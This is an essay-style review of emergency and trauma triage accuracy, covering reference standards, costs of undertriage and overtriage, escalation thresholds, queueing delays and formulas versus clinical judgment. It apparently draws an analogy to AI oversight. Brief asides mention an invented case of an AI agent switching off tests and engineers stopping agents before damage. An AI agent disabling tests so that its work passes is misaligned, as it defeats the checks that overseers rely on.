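These figures look much worse than the ones for adults, partly because of how serious events were defined. According to MDedge's *How Common Is Pediatric Emergency Mistriage*, the serious events for children included a toxicology consultation, a lumbar puncture and suicidality as the main complaint. A broader list gives nurses more patients to miss. MDedge also quotes the researchers as saying that nurses put more than 90% of the children at middle or low levels, so most of the overtriage must have come from wrongly predicting the resources a child would need.

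Some of those forecasts may have been right. SGEM's *Are ESI Levels Accurate for Triage of Pediatric Patients* (2025), a critical appraisal from an emergency medicine podcast, points out that the researchers could not count specialist consultations or simple procedures as resources. If a nurse gave a child with a cut level 4, expecting stitches, and the child got only stitches, the software would find no resources and record overtriage. SGEM accepts that the ESI often mistriages children but doubts the reported rate, and that seems right. The 34.1% mainly measures how well nurses predicted a restricted count of resources, so it is weak evidence that two in three children waited in the wrong place.

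### What counts as a serious case

Changing the reference standard can alter a result more than changing the triage scale. *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* (Zachariasse, Seiger and colleagues, 2017) covered 288,663 patients at two hospitals in Rotterdam and one in Lisbon. At one Rotterdam hospital, sensitivity for adults was 0.80 when a serious case meant death in the department or admission to intensive care. Sensitivity for the same patients and ratings fell to 0.47 under a broader standard that also counted very abnormal vital signs, emergency surgery within four hours and admission to a high care unit.

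Hospitals record death and intensive care reliably, which makes them convenient proxies for urgency, but they fit some patients badly. A man with a twisted testicle needs surgery within hours but will not normally go to intensive care. A patient with a terminal illness may die in hospital even though faster treatment would have changed nothing. Admission to any ward is an even looser measure, and 47 of the 66 studies in the 2019 review used it. Johansson, Ekwall and colleagues (2023), in *Development of outcomes for evaluating emergency care triage*, asked 18 Swedish triage experts which outcomes should count. The experts rejected ward admission more clearly than any other outcome. They agreed on 49 others, 38 for the top priority level and 11 for the next. The list covers conditions such as the twisted testicle, but nobody had yet tested it on patients.

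When a study counts only deaths and intensive care as serious outcomes, a patient whose allergic reaction was quickly cured looks overtriaged. Johansson and colleagues warn that early treatment can have the same effect in sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Successful treatment also distorts the measured sensitivity.

Suppose 100 patients need immediate treatment. Nurses rate 80 of them urgent, and prompt treatment keeps 30 of those 80 out of intensive care. The other 50 are admitted, as are all 20 patients the nurses missed. A researcher who counts only intensive care admissions as serious cases will find 70, of which the nurses rated 50 urgent, and will report a sensitivity of 71% when the true figure is 80%. The researcher will also count the 30 patients who avoided intensive care as overtriaged.

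The error can also make nurses look more accurate than they are. If a nurse gives a patient with a severe allergic reaction too low a priority, but a doctor happens to reach the patient in time, the patient survives and the researcher records no miss. A company's records will have both gaps if engineers sometimes stop an agent before it does any damage.

Patients can also get worse while they wait, and SGEM notes that a child who does so may have had the right level on arrival. In the Californian study of adults, the drug that most often marked a level 3 patient as undertriaged was concentrated dextrose, which treats low blood sugar. More than half of these patients were taking insulin or another drug that lowers blood sugar, and some of them may have been stable at triage and developed low blood sugar during a long wait. The study's time limits also make triage look more accurate when care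 is slower, because a level 2 patient who gets a breathing tube 50 minutes after arrival counts as undertriaged, while one who gets it after 70 minutes counts as correctly triaged.

Resource use has a different weakness, because it partly depends on the level the nurse assigned. A patient at level 3 usually goes to the main department, and one at level 5 may go to a fast-track area for minor cases. Sax and colleagues suggest that overtriage may have led doctors to use more resources. If a doctor orders an extra test because the nurse assigned a more urgent level, that test counts as evidence that the level was right. Some doctors also use about twice as many resources as others. *Validity of the Paediatric Canadian Triage Acuity Scale in a Tertiary Hospital* points out that researchers do not agree on what a resource is.

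A reference standard can also repeat the scale's own rules. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues, 2026) studied 74,564 visits by children with mental or behavioural symptoms, using limits for vital signs from the ESI handbook. A nurse who considered a fast heart rate at step D and kept the child at level 3, as the handbook allows, was counted as undertriaging the child. The handbook also puts children who are a danger to themselves or others at level 2, but the database did not record danger, so a suicidal child placed at level 2 with normal vital signs, little pain and no emergency drugs counted as overtriaged. Nurses put 83.5% of the children at level 2, so the missing information could account for much of the 57.1% overtriage reported.

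Sax and colleagues and Nguyen both excluded visits with no recorded triage level, which left out some of the sickest patients. In Boston, these visits accounted for less than 2% of visits by adults under 65 but 14.5% of that group's deaths and early intensive care admissions, presumably because staff took many of these patients straight to treatment. If staff had assigned all of these patients level 1, sensitivity in this age group would have been 88% instead of 86%.

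### Which patients nurses undertriage most often

In the Californian study of adults, nurses undertriaged 4.0% of Black patients and 3.1% of White patients. After adjustment for age, vital signs, other illnesses and several other factors, the risk was still 18.5% higher for Black patients, and 41% higher for Black men than for White women. Men, younger adults and people from poorer neighbourhoods also had a higher risk. Among children, nurses more often undertriaged boys, those aged six or over, those with other illnesses, and those who were Asian, Black or Hispanic.

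In Hoffmann and colleagues' study, raw undertriage rates barely differed by race, at 8.3% for Black children, 8.1% for Hispanic children and 8.5% for White children. After adjustment for hospital, age and other factors, the odds of undertriage were 28% higher for Black children and 46% higher for Hispanic children than for White children. For families who preferred Spanish, even the raw rate was higher, at 10.4% against 8.3% for English. The true gaps could be larger or smaller, because bias in later care can distort the standard used to judge triage. If doctors order too few tests for one group of patients, those patients look less ill in the records and some of their undertriage goes uncounted.

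The evidence on age seems contradictory until the denominators are clear. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that nurses undertriage older patients, yet Sax and colleagues found a lower adjusted risk in people over 80 than in young adults. Nguyen counted only patients who died or went to intensive care within a day:

| | Aged 18–64 | Aged 80 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cases that nurses put at levels 3–5 | 14.0% | 11.1% |
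| Missed critical cases per 100 stays | 0.55 | 1.42 |
| Specificity | 69.0% | 48.8% |

Nurses missed a smaller share of critical cases among the oldest patients. But critical illness is so much more common at that age that each of their visits was over twice as likely as a younger patient's to involve a missed critical case. Nurses also rated about half of the older patients without a critical outcome as urgent, so an urgent rating was a weaker sign of danger in that group. The Manchester scale also separated serious from minor cases least well in the oldest patients at all three hospitals.

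Several of the risk factors in the Californian study are already in hospital records. Among adults, undertriage was 30% more likely for patients taking insulin or a similar drug, and 37% more likely for those who had recently been in intensive care. A nurse with a few minutes per patient may not find these facts in the record, and SGEM doubts that triage nurses could consistently look up a child's medical history. Sax and colleagues propose an automatic flag for such patients. A fixed rule suits this task well because it only has to retrieve a recorded fact, and the nurse can still decide what that fact means for the patient.

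## Outcome studies: what undertriage and overtriage cost

When a nurse puts a seriously ill patient at level 3, the patient suffers only if the mistake delays treatment and the delay does harm. In *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026) measured the delay in the 21 Californian emergency departments where nurses had rated about a third of the sickest adults too low. They used records of 5,315,081 adult visits and adjusted for other differences between the patients.

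Undertriaged high-acuity patients waited 8 minutes longer for care than those whom nurses had rated correctly. Overtriaged low-acuity patients waited 3 minutes longer than correctly rated ones and spent 42 minutes longer in the department overall. The more urgent rating probably lengthens their wait by keeping them out of the fast-track area for minor cases.

*Current emergency room methods often overtriage children*, an account of the study by Kaiser Permanente, which runs the departments, reports no increased risk of death from undertriage or the delay. The study also examined admission to intensive care, but its abstract gives no result for it.

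### Why the average delay is so short

After a nurse assigns a triage level, other decisions can still change a patient's care. A nurse may notice that someone in the waiting room has got worse, and a doctor later examines the patients who stay. Some checks also happen whatever the level. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) studied 5,929 patients with one of three emergencies at the same departments. Nurses had undertriaged 16.1% of those with a major heart attack by placing them at level 3. But every department required triage nurses to quickly arrange an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, for patients who might be having a heart attack. The test was typically ordered within five minutes of arrival for both undertriaged and correctly triaged patients, so the rule seems to have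 kept undertriage from delaying the order.

Similarly, in the invented example of the disabled test, an AI company could have software rerun every test the agent switched off, and accept the fix only after that. The engineer's first impression of the case would then matter less.

No such universal test exists for aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) or subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). More than half of the patients with these conditions had unusual symptoms, and undertriage delayed their care more.

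| Typical minutes from arrival | Undertriaged | Correctly triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage: scan ordered | 15.2 | 12.8 |
| Haemorrhage: blood pressure drug ordered | 118.3 | 85.0 |
| Dissection: scan ordered | 46.1 | 37.2 |
| Dissection: beta blocker ordered | 48.3 | 30.7 |
| Dissection: patient leaves the department | 359 | 295 |

Sax and colleagues cite estimates that a tear near the heart kills 0.5% to 2% of patients in each hour after symptoms begin. If undertriage delayed surgery by the full 64 minutes, it would cause about one extra death in every 50 to 200 such patients. The 2025 study did not measure deaths, and an average over all patients would not reveal the extra deaths because the departments diagnosed only 480 dissections in five years, about one in every 11,000 adult visits.

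An average delay can hide a few very long ones in the same way. Suppose 990 of 1,000 undertriaged patients wait five minutes too long and the other ten wait five hours too long. The average delay is about 8 minutes. For the three emergencies, the researchers reported geometric means, which behave much like medians and give very long waits even less weight.

The group's definition of undertriage may also shorten the measured delay. It has time limits, so a patient treated late enough counts as correctly triaged, and some of those who waited longest would drop out of the undertriaged group. The 2025 study left out length of stay for heart attacks because of a similar problem.

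Slow transfer to intensive care may harm the patients at highest risk. Physician's Weekly summarises a Dutch study of patients who went from the emergency department to intensive care at 12 hospitals. After adjustment, the time this took had no overall link with death. But in the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk, those who waited more than 3.4 hours had 1.24 times the odds of dying. The confidence interval ran from 1.00 to 1.54, so the evidence is weak.

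### Why death rates are hard to compare

Even before triage, the undertriaged patients in the 2026 study had more chronic illness, took more high-risk drugs and had used more health care recently than the correctly triaged ones. Without adjustment for these differences, undertriage would look more dangerous than it is.

A second difference has the opposite effect, making undertriage look safer than it is. Nurses miss some patients because those patients do not yet look ill, so the correctly triaged group contains more of the patients who were plainly in danger on arrival. Kaiser Permanente suggests that subtle early symptoms explain some undertriage in children. *Predictors of delayed recognition of critical illness* found that patients with lower initial severity scores were more likely to have their critical illness recognised late. After the researchers balanced the groups statistically,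 late recognition was associated with 1.82 times the odds of lasting organ failure or death within 28 days.

Raw death rates can make trauma teams, groups of specialists who gather to receive an injured patient, look harmful or helpful. *Characteristics and demography of low energy fall injuries* covers patients over 60. Of the severely injured patients who got a trauma team, 42.6% died within 30 days, compared with 25.6% of those who did not. Staff had probably called teams for the patients who looked worst, and the teams surely did not cause the extra deaths. *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents* cites the reverse pattern from research by Tignanelli and colleagues, in which 30% of patients who qualified for a full team but did not get one died, compared with 21% of correctly triaged patients.

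Sax and colleagues could adjust for age, diagnoses and vital signs, but hospital records rarely show how ill a person looked at the triage desk. Their result on deaths is reassuring about an ordinary undertriaged patient in a department with many later checks, but it is weak evidence that undertriage does no harm.

### What happens when later checks are weaker

Ambulance crews choose the hospital, so their triage decision is harder to undo. For them, undertriage means taking a severely injured patient somewhere other than a trauma centre, which has the surgeons and equipment for major injuries. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which severely injured patients who went straight to a trauma centre were 30% less likely to die within 48 hours. *Mortality of trauma patients treated at trauma centers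 compared to non-trauma centers* gives a range of 15% to 32% from international studies.

Transferring undertriaged patients to a higher-level centre can reduce some of the harm. *The influence of inter-hospital transfers on mortality in severely injured patients* followed 1,065 severely injured Dutch patients whom ambulance crews had taken to lower-level centres. After adjustment, those who were transferred to a higher-level centre were 74% less likely to die within 24 hours and 35% less likely to die within 30 days. The 24-hour figure may exaggerate the benefit, because patients had to survive long enough to be transferred.

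*Effect of under triage on early mortality after major pediatric trauma* estimates that, among injured children in the French Alps, undertriage raised the risk of death within a day by 3.1 or 6.0 percentage points, depending on the method of adjustment. Only 19 of the 1,143 children died, so neither estimate is precise. *Evaluation of Prehospital Undertriage in Relation to Trauma Team Activation*, a small German study, found no worse outcome after undertriage. But all 12 of its hospitals were top-level trauma centres, and undertriage there meant only that nobody had called the team in advance. The patient, like an undertriaged patient in a Californian waiting room, was already in a building with the right surgeons.

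Deaths after undertriage can also cluster in one kind of case. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* records that 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients in 2023 had no trauma team to receive them, and 38 of them died. Of those 38, 37 had had a low-energy fall and 36 were over 64. Many might have died anyway, given their age. Still, written criteria for trauma care mostly describe more dramatic events. Ontario's 2015 rules for ambulance crews list falls of six metres or more, vehicle crashes and penetrating wounds, but not ground-level falls in older adults.

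Telephone triage offers even fewer chances to notice a mistake, because the caller stays at home. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* covers 40,261 adults who rang a British health line in the spring of 2020. Staff advised 24,335 of them to look after themselves or seek a non-urgent assessment, and 310 of these later died or needed organ support. Those 310 made up about a quarter of all serious outcomes, though some of them may have been well enough to stay at home when they rang. People who rang twice had 1.77 times the odds of a serious outcome, and a fixed rule could easily include a count of calls.

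Telephone staff may also lack the facts they need. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, actors rang 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres about problems of low or moderate urgency. Staff asked only 21% of the questions the agreed standard required. They rated urgency too low in 41% of calls and too high in 1%.

*Patient safety in remote primary care encounters* draws on 95 British incident reports, almost all about telephone calls, and describes two deaths, with the details fictionalised. In one, a woman in her seventies with sudden breathlessness rang her doctor's surgery. The receptionist promised to put her on the list for an emergency call-back, but was distracted by a patient in the waiting room and did not add her. The woman died at home that afternoon. The receptionist had given the call a high priority, but nobody checked that the call-back happened.

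In the other case, an out-of-hours telephone service diagnosed constipation in an elderly woman, and her own doctor then prescribed laxatives without seeing her. She had a trapped hernia blocking her bowel and died in the operating theatre. An examination by her doctor might have exposed the first error. Incident reports cannot give a rate of harm, because they leave out the calls that ended well. They do show how an error could survive a second review at an AI company if the second reviewer reads only the first reviewer's summary.

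### How trauma systems set error targets

Trauma systems decide in advance how much undertriage and overtriage they will accept. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* gives the undertriage limit as 5% in American guidance and 10% in Dutch guidance. For overtriage, the Taipei study puts the American limit at 35%, while *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems* puts it at 50%. Either way, the targets allow several times as much overtriage as undertriage. The Taipei study reports that no inclusive trauma system (one that involves all of a region's hospitals) meets the undertriage limits while keeping overtriage acceptable.

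In Ontario, Tillmann and colleagues found that 63.5% of 37,174 severely injured patients went first to a hospital that was not a trauma centre, while 52.9% of the patients who went directly to trauma centres had minor injuries. The 2015 rules immediately cut undertriage by 15.2%, but undertriage then rose by 2.4% a year. At that pace, most of the reduction would disappear within five years.

The 5% limit is less strict than it sounds. *Trauma team activation and triage of severely injured patients* explains that the American College of Surgeons divides the number of missed patients by the number of all patients who did not get the highest level of team, whereas Swedish guidelines divide it by the number of severely injured patients. If 100 of 1,000 injured people are severely hurt, and staff call the full team for 80 of them and for 120 others, they miss 20 severely injured people. The rate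 is 20% by the Swedish method but 2.5% (20/800) by the American one, which is within the limit.

*A regional trauma system to optimize the pre-hospital triage of trauma patients* shows that a lower undertriage rate can come with more overtriage. Patients whose injuries were graded for severity before hospital had less undertriage than the rest (17.6% against 37.2%) but more overtriage (76.6% against 57.3%). *Direct transport vs secondary transfer to level I trauma centers* estimates overtriage at 60% and undertriage leading to death at only 0.15% for road crashes in the Paris region.

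American trauma centres combine fixed triggers with judgement. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires eight criteria for calling the highest-level trauma team. Seven describe the patient's condition or treatment, such as a blood pressure below 90 or a gunshot wound to the chest. The eighth is "Emergency physician's discretion". Under these criteria, a doctor can call the team for a patient who meets none of the other seven, but cannot withhold it from a patient who meets one.

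### A threshold from the two costs

Whether to escalate a particular case depends on how likely it is to be serious and on the cost of each kind of error, so a percentage target is not enough to decide it. Let p be the probability that the case is serious, C_miss the cost of failing to escalate a serious case, and C_false the cost of escalating one that is not serious. Both costs are measured relative to the right decision, which has a cost of zero.

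- Escalating is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false.
- Not escalating is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_miss.

Escalation is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false. Rearranged, this gives the threshold:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a serious case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to catch one more serious case. The threshold for escalating is therefore 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. An engineer who thinks the odd instruction from the scheduling agent has a 2% chance of being serious should escalate it, even though it is almost certainly harmless.

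The rule can also help judge a new tool. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) modelled what AI-assisted triage might do in 10,000 emergency visits. They projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms. Even the least favourable combination, 120 more false alarms and 12 fewer misses, is ten extra false alarms for each extra illness caught. If a missed illness is treated as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that trade is well worth making, though nobody has observed these projected results in a hospital.

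But the same ratio is unworkable for the British health line. Of the callers whom staff advised to stay at home or seek non-urgent care, 1.3% died or needed organ support. That is above 1%, so under the rule staff would have to send all 24,335 for urgent assessment unless they could tell these callers apart. Sax and colleagues similarly write that making sure nurses never undertriage a possible dissection or haemorrhage "would overwhelm ED resources".

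### How false alarms delay true cases

The threshold rule treats C_false as a constant. In practice, each false alarm takes up a reviewer's time and delays the serious cases behind it. Putting urgent cases first does not solve this, because the false alarms are also rated urgent.

Queueing theory gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If alarms arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and one engineer can review μ an hour and takes them in order, the average wait before a review starts is

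W = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

This is the standard formula for a single queue in which review times vary randomly. One more alarm an hour lengthens everyone's wait by about 1 / (μ − λ)² hours. If s serious cases arrive each hour, and an hour's delay to one of them costs d, then the full cost of a false alarm is

C_false = c + s × d / (μ − λ)²

where c is the cost of the engineer's time alone. Take an engineer who can review ten alarms an hour, one of which is serious. Let c be 1, let a miss cost 99 and let an hour's delay to a serious case cost 20.

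| Alarms an hour | Average wait | Full cost of a false alarm | Threshold for escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 minutes | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| 8 | 24 minutes | 6 | 5.7% |
| 9 | 54 minutes | 21 | 17.5% |

At ten alarms an hour, the queue grows without limit. The table still overstates the benefit of escalation, because escalated cases join the same queue and so gain less from being escalated. A company that sets a 1% threshold on a quiet day and keeps it will therefore escalate far too many cases on a busy day, when a single fault may be setting off many alarms at once.

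This probably happens in emergency departments already. Kaiser Permanente quotes Sax as saying that overtriage can add to waiting times and crowding. If 300 of every 1,000 patients are overtriaged and each stays 42 minutes longer, they spend an extra 210 hours in the department in total. The ten or so undertriaged high-acuity patients in the same 1,000 lose a total of 80 minutes. An hour matters far more to a patient with a torn artery than to one with a sprain, but some of the 210 hours may add to the sicker patient's wait.

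Better routing is another remedy besides raising the threshold. INFORMS's *Simple Triage Protocol Cuts ER Wait Times Without Adding Beds or Staff* describes a 13-week trial with 11,015 patients at a Mayo Clinic department in Arizona. Researchers predicted which patients would need a bed, used a model of patient flow to work out the best routing, and turned it into a short decision tree for staff. Using the tree to decide who needed a bed cut the average stay by 11 minutes, or 4.2%, without refusing anyone care, and no more patients than before came back within 72 hours.

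## Head-to-head comparisons of protocol and unaided judgment

The accuracy studies report error rates for nurses using a written scale. Those rates cannot show whether the scale helped, because the studies have no second rating of each patient by someone who ignored the scale. Few hospitals have collected such ratings.

### Nurses with a scale and phlebotomists with a glance

Iversen, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A simple clinical assessment is superior to systematic triage*, recorded 6,383 visits to the emergency department of North Zealand University Hospital in Denmark over four months in 2013, excluding minor injuries. Of these visits, 6,290 received both ratings.

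One rating came from 64 trained nurses using Danish Emergency Process Triage. This scale gives one colour for the patient's vital signs and another for the main complaint, and the more urgent colour counts. A nurse may raise the result by one level but may not lower it, so the scale is close to a fixed rule. The other rating, called "eyeball triage", came from ten phlebotomists and ten medical students, who all drew blood and had no formal training in assessing patients. They saw the patient straight after the nurse, without knowing the nurse's rating, asked about the main complaint if they could, and chose a colour.

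Within 30 days, 263 patients died, 58 of them in the first 48 hours. The hazard ratios below compare the death rate in each colour group with the rate among patients rated green, the least urgent.

| Rating | 30 days, scale | 30 days, eyeball | 48 hours, scale | 48 hours, eyeball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Orange | 2.6 | 7.6 | 2.2 | 17.1 |
| Red | 19.1 | 27.1 | 30.9 | 128.7 |

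The orange row is the most informative because the 30-day confidence intervals for the two methods do not overlap there (1.8 to 3.6 for the scale, 5.1 to 11.2 for the glance). The intervals overlap for red patients, who were few.

A hazard ratio can also be large simply because hardly anyone in the green group died, so counts are easier to judge. Iversen's *Comparison of systematic triage with clinical assessment in prediction of short-term mortality* (2015), an earlier abstract on the same patients, gives the share of green and yellow patients who survived 30 days: 97.6% for the glance and 96.8% for the scale. Together with the size of each group, that gives these approximate counts:

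| | Rated orange or red | Of these, died within 30 days | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1,742 | 117 | 45% |
| Eyeball | 1,134 | 139 | 53% |

The phlebotomists classed a third fewer patients as urgent, yet included more of those who died. Judged by deaths, they reduced both undertriage and overtriage rather than trading one for the other.

The two methods agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.05). Given how many patients each method put in each colour, they would have agreed on about 34% of patients by chance, and must actually have agreed on about 38%. Yet both predicted death to some extent, so they probably used different information. The low kappa also makes it unlikely that the phlebotomists were influenced by monitors or treatment that the nurses had just started.

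### What a glance may be detecting

Iversen and colleagues conclude that the glance is better at predicting short-term death, and the figures from this hospital support that. It is less certain that the glance would make for better triage. Weber (2019), in *Triage*, an editorial on the study, points out that it took place at one hospital, using a scale that few other countries use, and that nobody checked whether two phlebotomists would have given the same patient the same colour. Staff also treated patients according to the scale, so successful treatment may have made its predictions look worse than they were. And the phlebotomists' ratings had no consequences, so they were free to be blunter than a nurse.

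The most serious doubt is that the phlebotomists may have recognized frailty rather than urgency. A glance can identify a bedridden patient of 88 who is likely to die within the month however quickly a doctor comes, and a study that measures deaths counts this as a success even if the case was not urgent. The phlebotomists could see roughly how old each patient was, but the scale's two inputs did not include age. *One Score Fits All?*, a review of warning scores for older patients, describes another Danish study in which a score based on vital signs underestimated the risk of death in people over 80, possibly because vital signs miss frailty. A rule can easily include a date of birth, so it would have been fairer to compare the glance with the scale plus the patient's age.

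The 48-hour results suggest that frailty is not the whole explanation, since the gap for orange patients was wider at 48 hours than at 30 days. But with 58 deaths spread over four colours, those ratios are imprecise, and some patients arrive in the last two days of a long illness. *The Copenhagen Triage Algorithm is non-inferior to a traditional triage algorithm* (Hasselbalch, Pries-Heje and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger Danish trial of a scale that includes the nurse's own assessment. That scale predicted death better than a standard scale at 30, 60 and 90 days but no better at one, two or seven days, a pattern that fits the frailty explanation better. Frailty probably accounts for part of the phlebotomists' advantage, but nobody has measured how much.

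Weber also cites a 2011 comparison by Storm-Versloot and colleagues, in which nurses triaging informally undertriaged 8.3% of patients, compared with 11.2% using the Manchester system and 13.5% using the ESI. The reference standard was expert opinion, which may favour informal triage because both rely on an overall impression rather than a flowchart. The three methods did not differ significantly in resource use or length of stay. Storm-Versloot's team still preferred a formal scale, to make decisions uniform and transparent.

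### A formula fitted to outcomes

A study at Bern University Hospital in Switzerland had the opposite result. It covered 8,607 emergency admissions over a year, and 398 of the patients died in hospital. When each patient arrived, the emergency nurse rated their risk of dying during the stay on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers then built a formula for the same risk from the facts available on arrival.

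The researchers compared the nurses with the formula by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The nurses scored 0.78 and the formula 0.92. (In the Danish study, the scale scored 0.62 and the phlebotomists 0.73 for death within 30 days.) The nurses tended to rate low-risk patients too high and the highest-risk patients too low. When the researchers tested the nurse's estimate as an extra input to the formula, their selection procedure dropped it.

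The formula is a logistic regression, in which each finding multiplies the odds of death by a fixed amount. Poor circulation in the skin multiplies them by about 4, and deep coma multiplies them by about 93 compared with being awake. A patient with both has odds about 380 times as high as an otherwise identical patient with neither. A nurse will notice both signs but is unlikely to multiply their effects, let alone combine them with age, blood pressure and oxygen.

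The comparison makes the formula look somewhat better than it is. The researchers tested it by resampling their own patients, not at another hospital, and they excluded patients treated as outpatients. Many of the deaths were also easy to foresee, since 41% of the patients who died had arrived with a breathing tube. Triage nurses don't normally have to forecast death over a whole hospital stay. The formula also relied on the nurse's own assessment for one of its inputs, the diagnostic category.

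The Bern and Danish results plausibly differ because the protocols were developed differently. Weber notes that most triage scales were written by consensus and tested afterwards, and untrained raters beat a scale of this kind in Denmark. The Bern researchers chose and weighted their inputs according to which patients had died, and included age. Their formula beat trained nurses. Both count as protocols, so neither result establishes whether protocols in general beat unaided judgment.

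### The argument from psychology

In 1954, well before hospitals had five-level triage scales, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and a statistical rule had predicted the same outcomes. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the rule did at least as well as the clinicians in every study, once a statistical error in one of them had been corrected.

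By 1996 there were 136 such studies, on outcomes from medical diagnoses to parole violations. Grove and Meehl counted a win only when the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The formula won in 64 studies, the clinicians won in 8, and the two were roughly level in 64. The eight had no obvious feature in common, and the clinicians' experience made little or no difference. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found formulas about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the method of analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), covering 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found formulas somewhat more accurate.

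In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the formula's information and more. One of these studies, from 1943, compared predictions of students' first-year grades. The formula used a test score and school marks. The counsellors also had several other test results, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

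In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment, a formula added up 30 ratings of each patient, many of them psychiatrists' own impressions. Among patients who went into remission, the formula predicted the outcome correctly for 90%, while the psychiatric staff's overall judgment was right for 52%. This suggests that the psychiatrists noticed things that mattered but combined them badly. Grove and Meehl therefore see no objection to a formula that uses a skilled clinician's rating or an adjective from a nurse's notes.

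They also advise clinics without a suitable formula to build one from the pooled opinions of local experts, and expect it to do at least as well as the experts. This approach would suit an AI company, which may have too few confirmed serious incidents to fit a formula. But the Danish result is a reason for caution, because triage scales are also mostly pooled expert opinion, and the one tested there did worse than judgments made at a glance.

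Meehl allowed for exceptions, and the best known is the broken leg. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that the professor broke a leg this morning. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have shown up in the data, so anyone who knows about this one should ignore the formula.

But people may see broken legs where there are none. With a yes-or-no prediction, overriding a formula improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. Suppose a formula is right in 850 of 1,000 cases. A clinician spots ten real broken legs and overrides the formula in each, which raises the total to 860. If the clinician also overrides it in 60 other cases and is right in 20, that adds 20 correct answers and loses 40, so the total drops to 840.

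The calculation is different in triage because a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm. At the earlier ratio of 99 to 1, raising a case's priority is worthwhile if more than 1 in 100 such overrides are right, but lowering it is worthwhile only if more than 99 in 100 are. This supports the Danish rule that nurses may raise a patient's level but not lower it.

### Trials that put judgment into a protocol

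In the Copenhagen trial, nurses using the Copenhagen Triage Algorithm scored a patient's vital signs to get a triage colour, which they could then raise by up to two levels or lower by one without giving a reason. Two hospitals alternated between this method and a standard scale almost identical to the one in the eyeball study, with a coin toss deciding the order. The trial covered 45,347 visits and aimed to show that the 30-day death rate under the new method was no more than half a percentage point higher.

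It succeeded, with 3.42% of patients dying under the Copenhagen algorithm and 3.43% under the standard scale. The confidence interval for the difference was about a third of a percentage point either way. Nurses using the algorithm rated far fewer patients orange (16.4% against 29.0%). The algorithm's sensitivity for 30-day death was lower, at 44% against 52%, and its specificity was higher, at 81% against 69%.

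Among 1,000 such patients, about 34 die within 30 days. Nurses using the Copenhagen algorithm would rate about 15 of those 34 as urgent, compared with 18 under the standard scale, and would raise about 116 fewer false alarms. That reduction would not make up for the three additional patients not rated urgent if each were a true miss, 99 times as bad as a false alarm. But faster care might not have saved them, and the trial found no extra deaths.

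Two features of the trial limit what it can prove about judgment. Average waits for treatment differed by only a minute or two between the methods, so the colours may not have affected care enough for harm to appear. The Copenhagen algorithm also made two changes to the standard scale: it dropped the list of complaints and added the nurse's adjustment. Without a third group triaged on vital signs alone, the trial can't separate the effect of the adjustment from that of dropping the list.

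A trial on hospital wards came closer to isolating it. Nielsen, Langkjær and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical assessment as a part of an early warning score*, compared a standard warning score based on vital signs with a version that nursing staff could adjust. Eight Danish hospitals used each version in turn, for 90,964 patients in all. Within 30 days, 4.6% of patients died with the adjustable score and 4.3% with the standard one. The difference of 0.22 percentage points had a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.48, just inside the half-point margin the trial allowed. If the difference is real, it means one extra death in about 450 patients. The researchers had hoped that adjustment would reduce routine measurements, but these fell only from 3.14 to 3.10 per patient per day. Surgical patients died more often with the adjustable score than with the standard one, and Nielsen and colleagues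 advise caution in that group.

The CONCERN Early Warning System, developed by researchers led from Columbia University, uses nurses' behavior to detect their worry about a patient. Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs change, but *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, which describes the framework behind the system, notes that colleagues rarely read the comments in which nurses record this. UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* lists some of the signs of worry, such as extra checks of vital signs, checks in the middle of the night, and more of the drugs that nurses give only when needed. A machine-learning model turns such patterns into an hourly risk score, which the whole team can see as green, yellow or red.

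The trial randomised 74 hospital units in two American health systems and covered 60,893 hospital stays. Liu's summary for clinicians gives a hazard ratio for death in hospital of 0.64 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78) compared with usual care. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* adds that patients in the CONCERN units were about 25% more likely to move to intensive care. This is consistent with staff acting earlier, but it also means the benefit required more intensive care beds.

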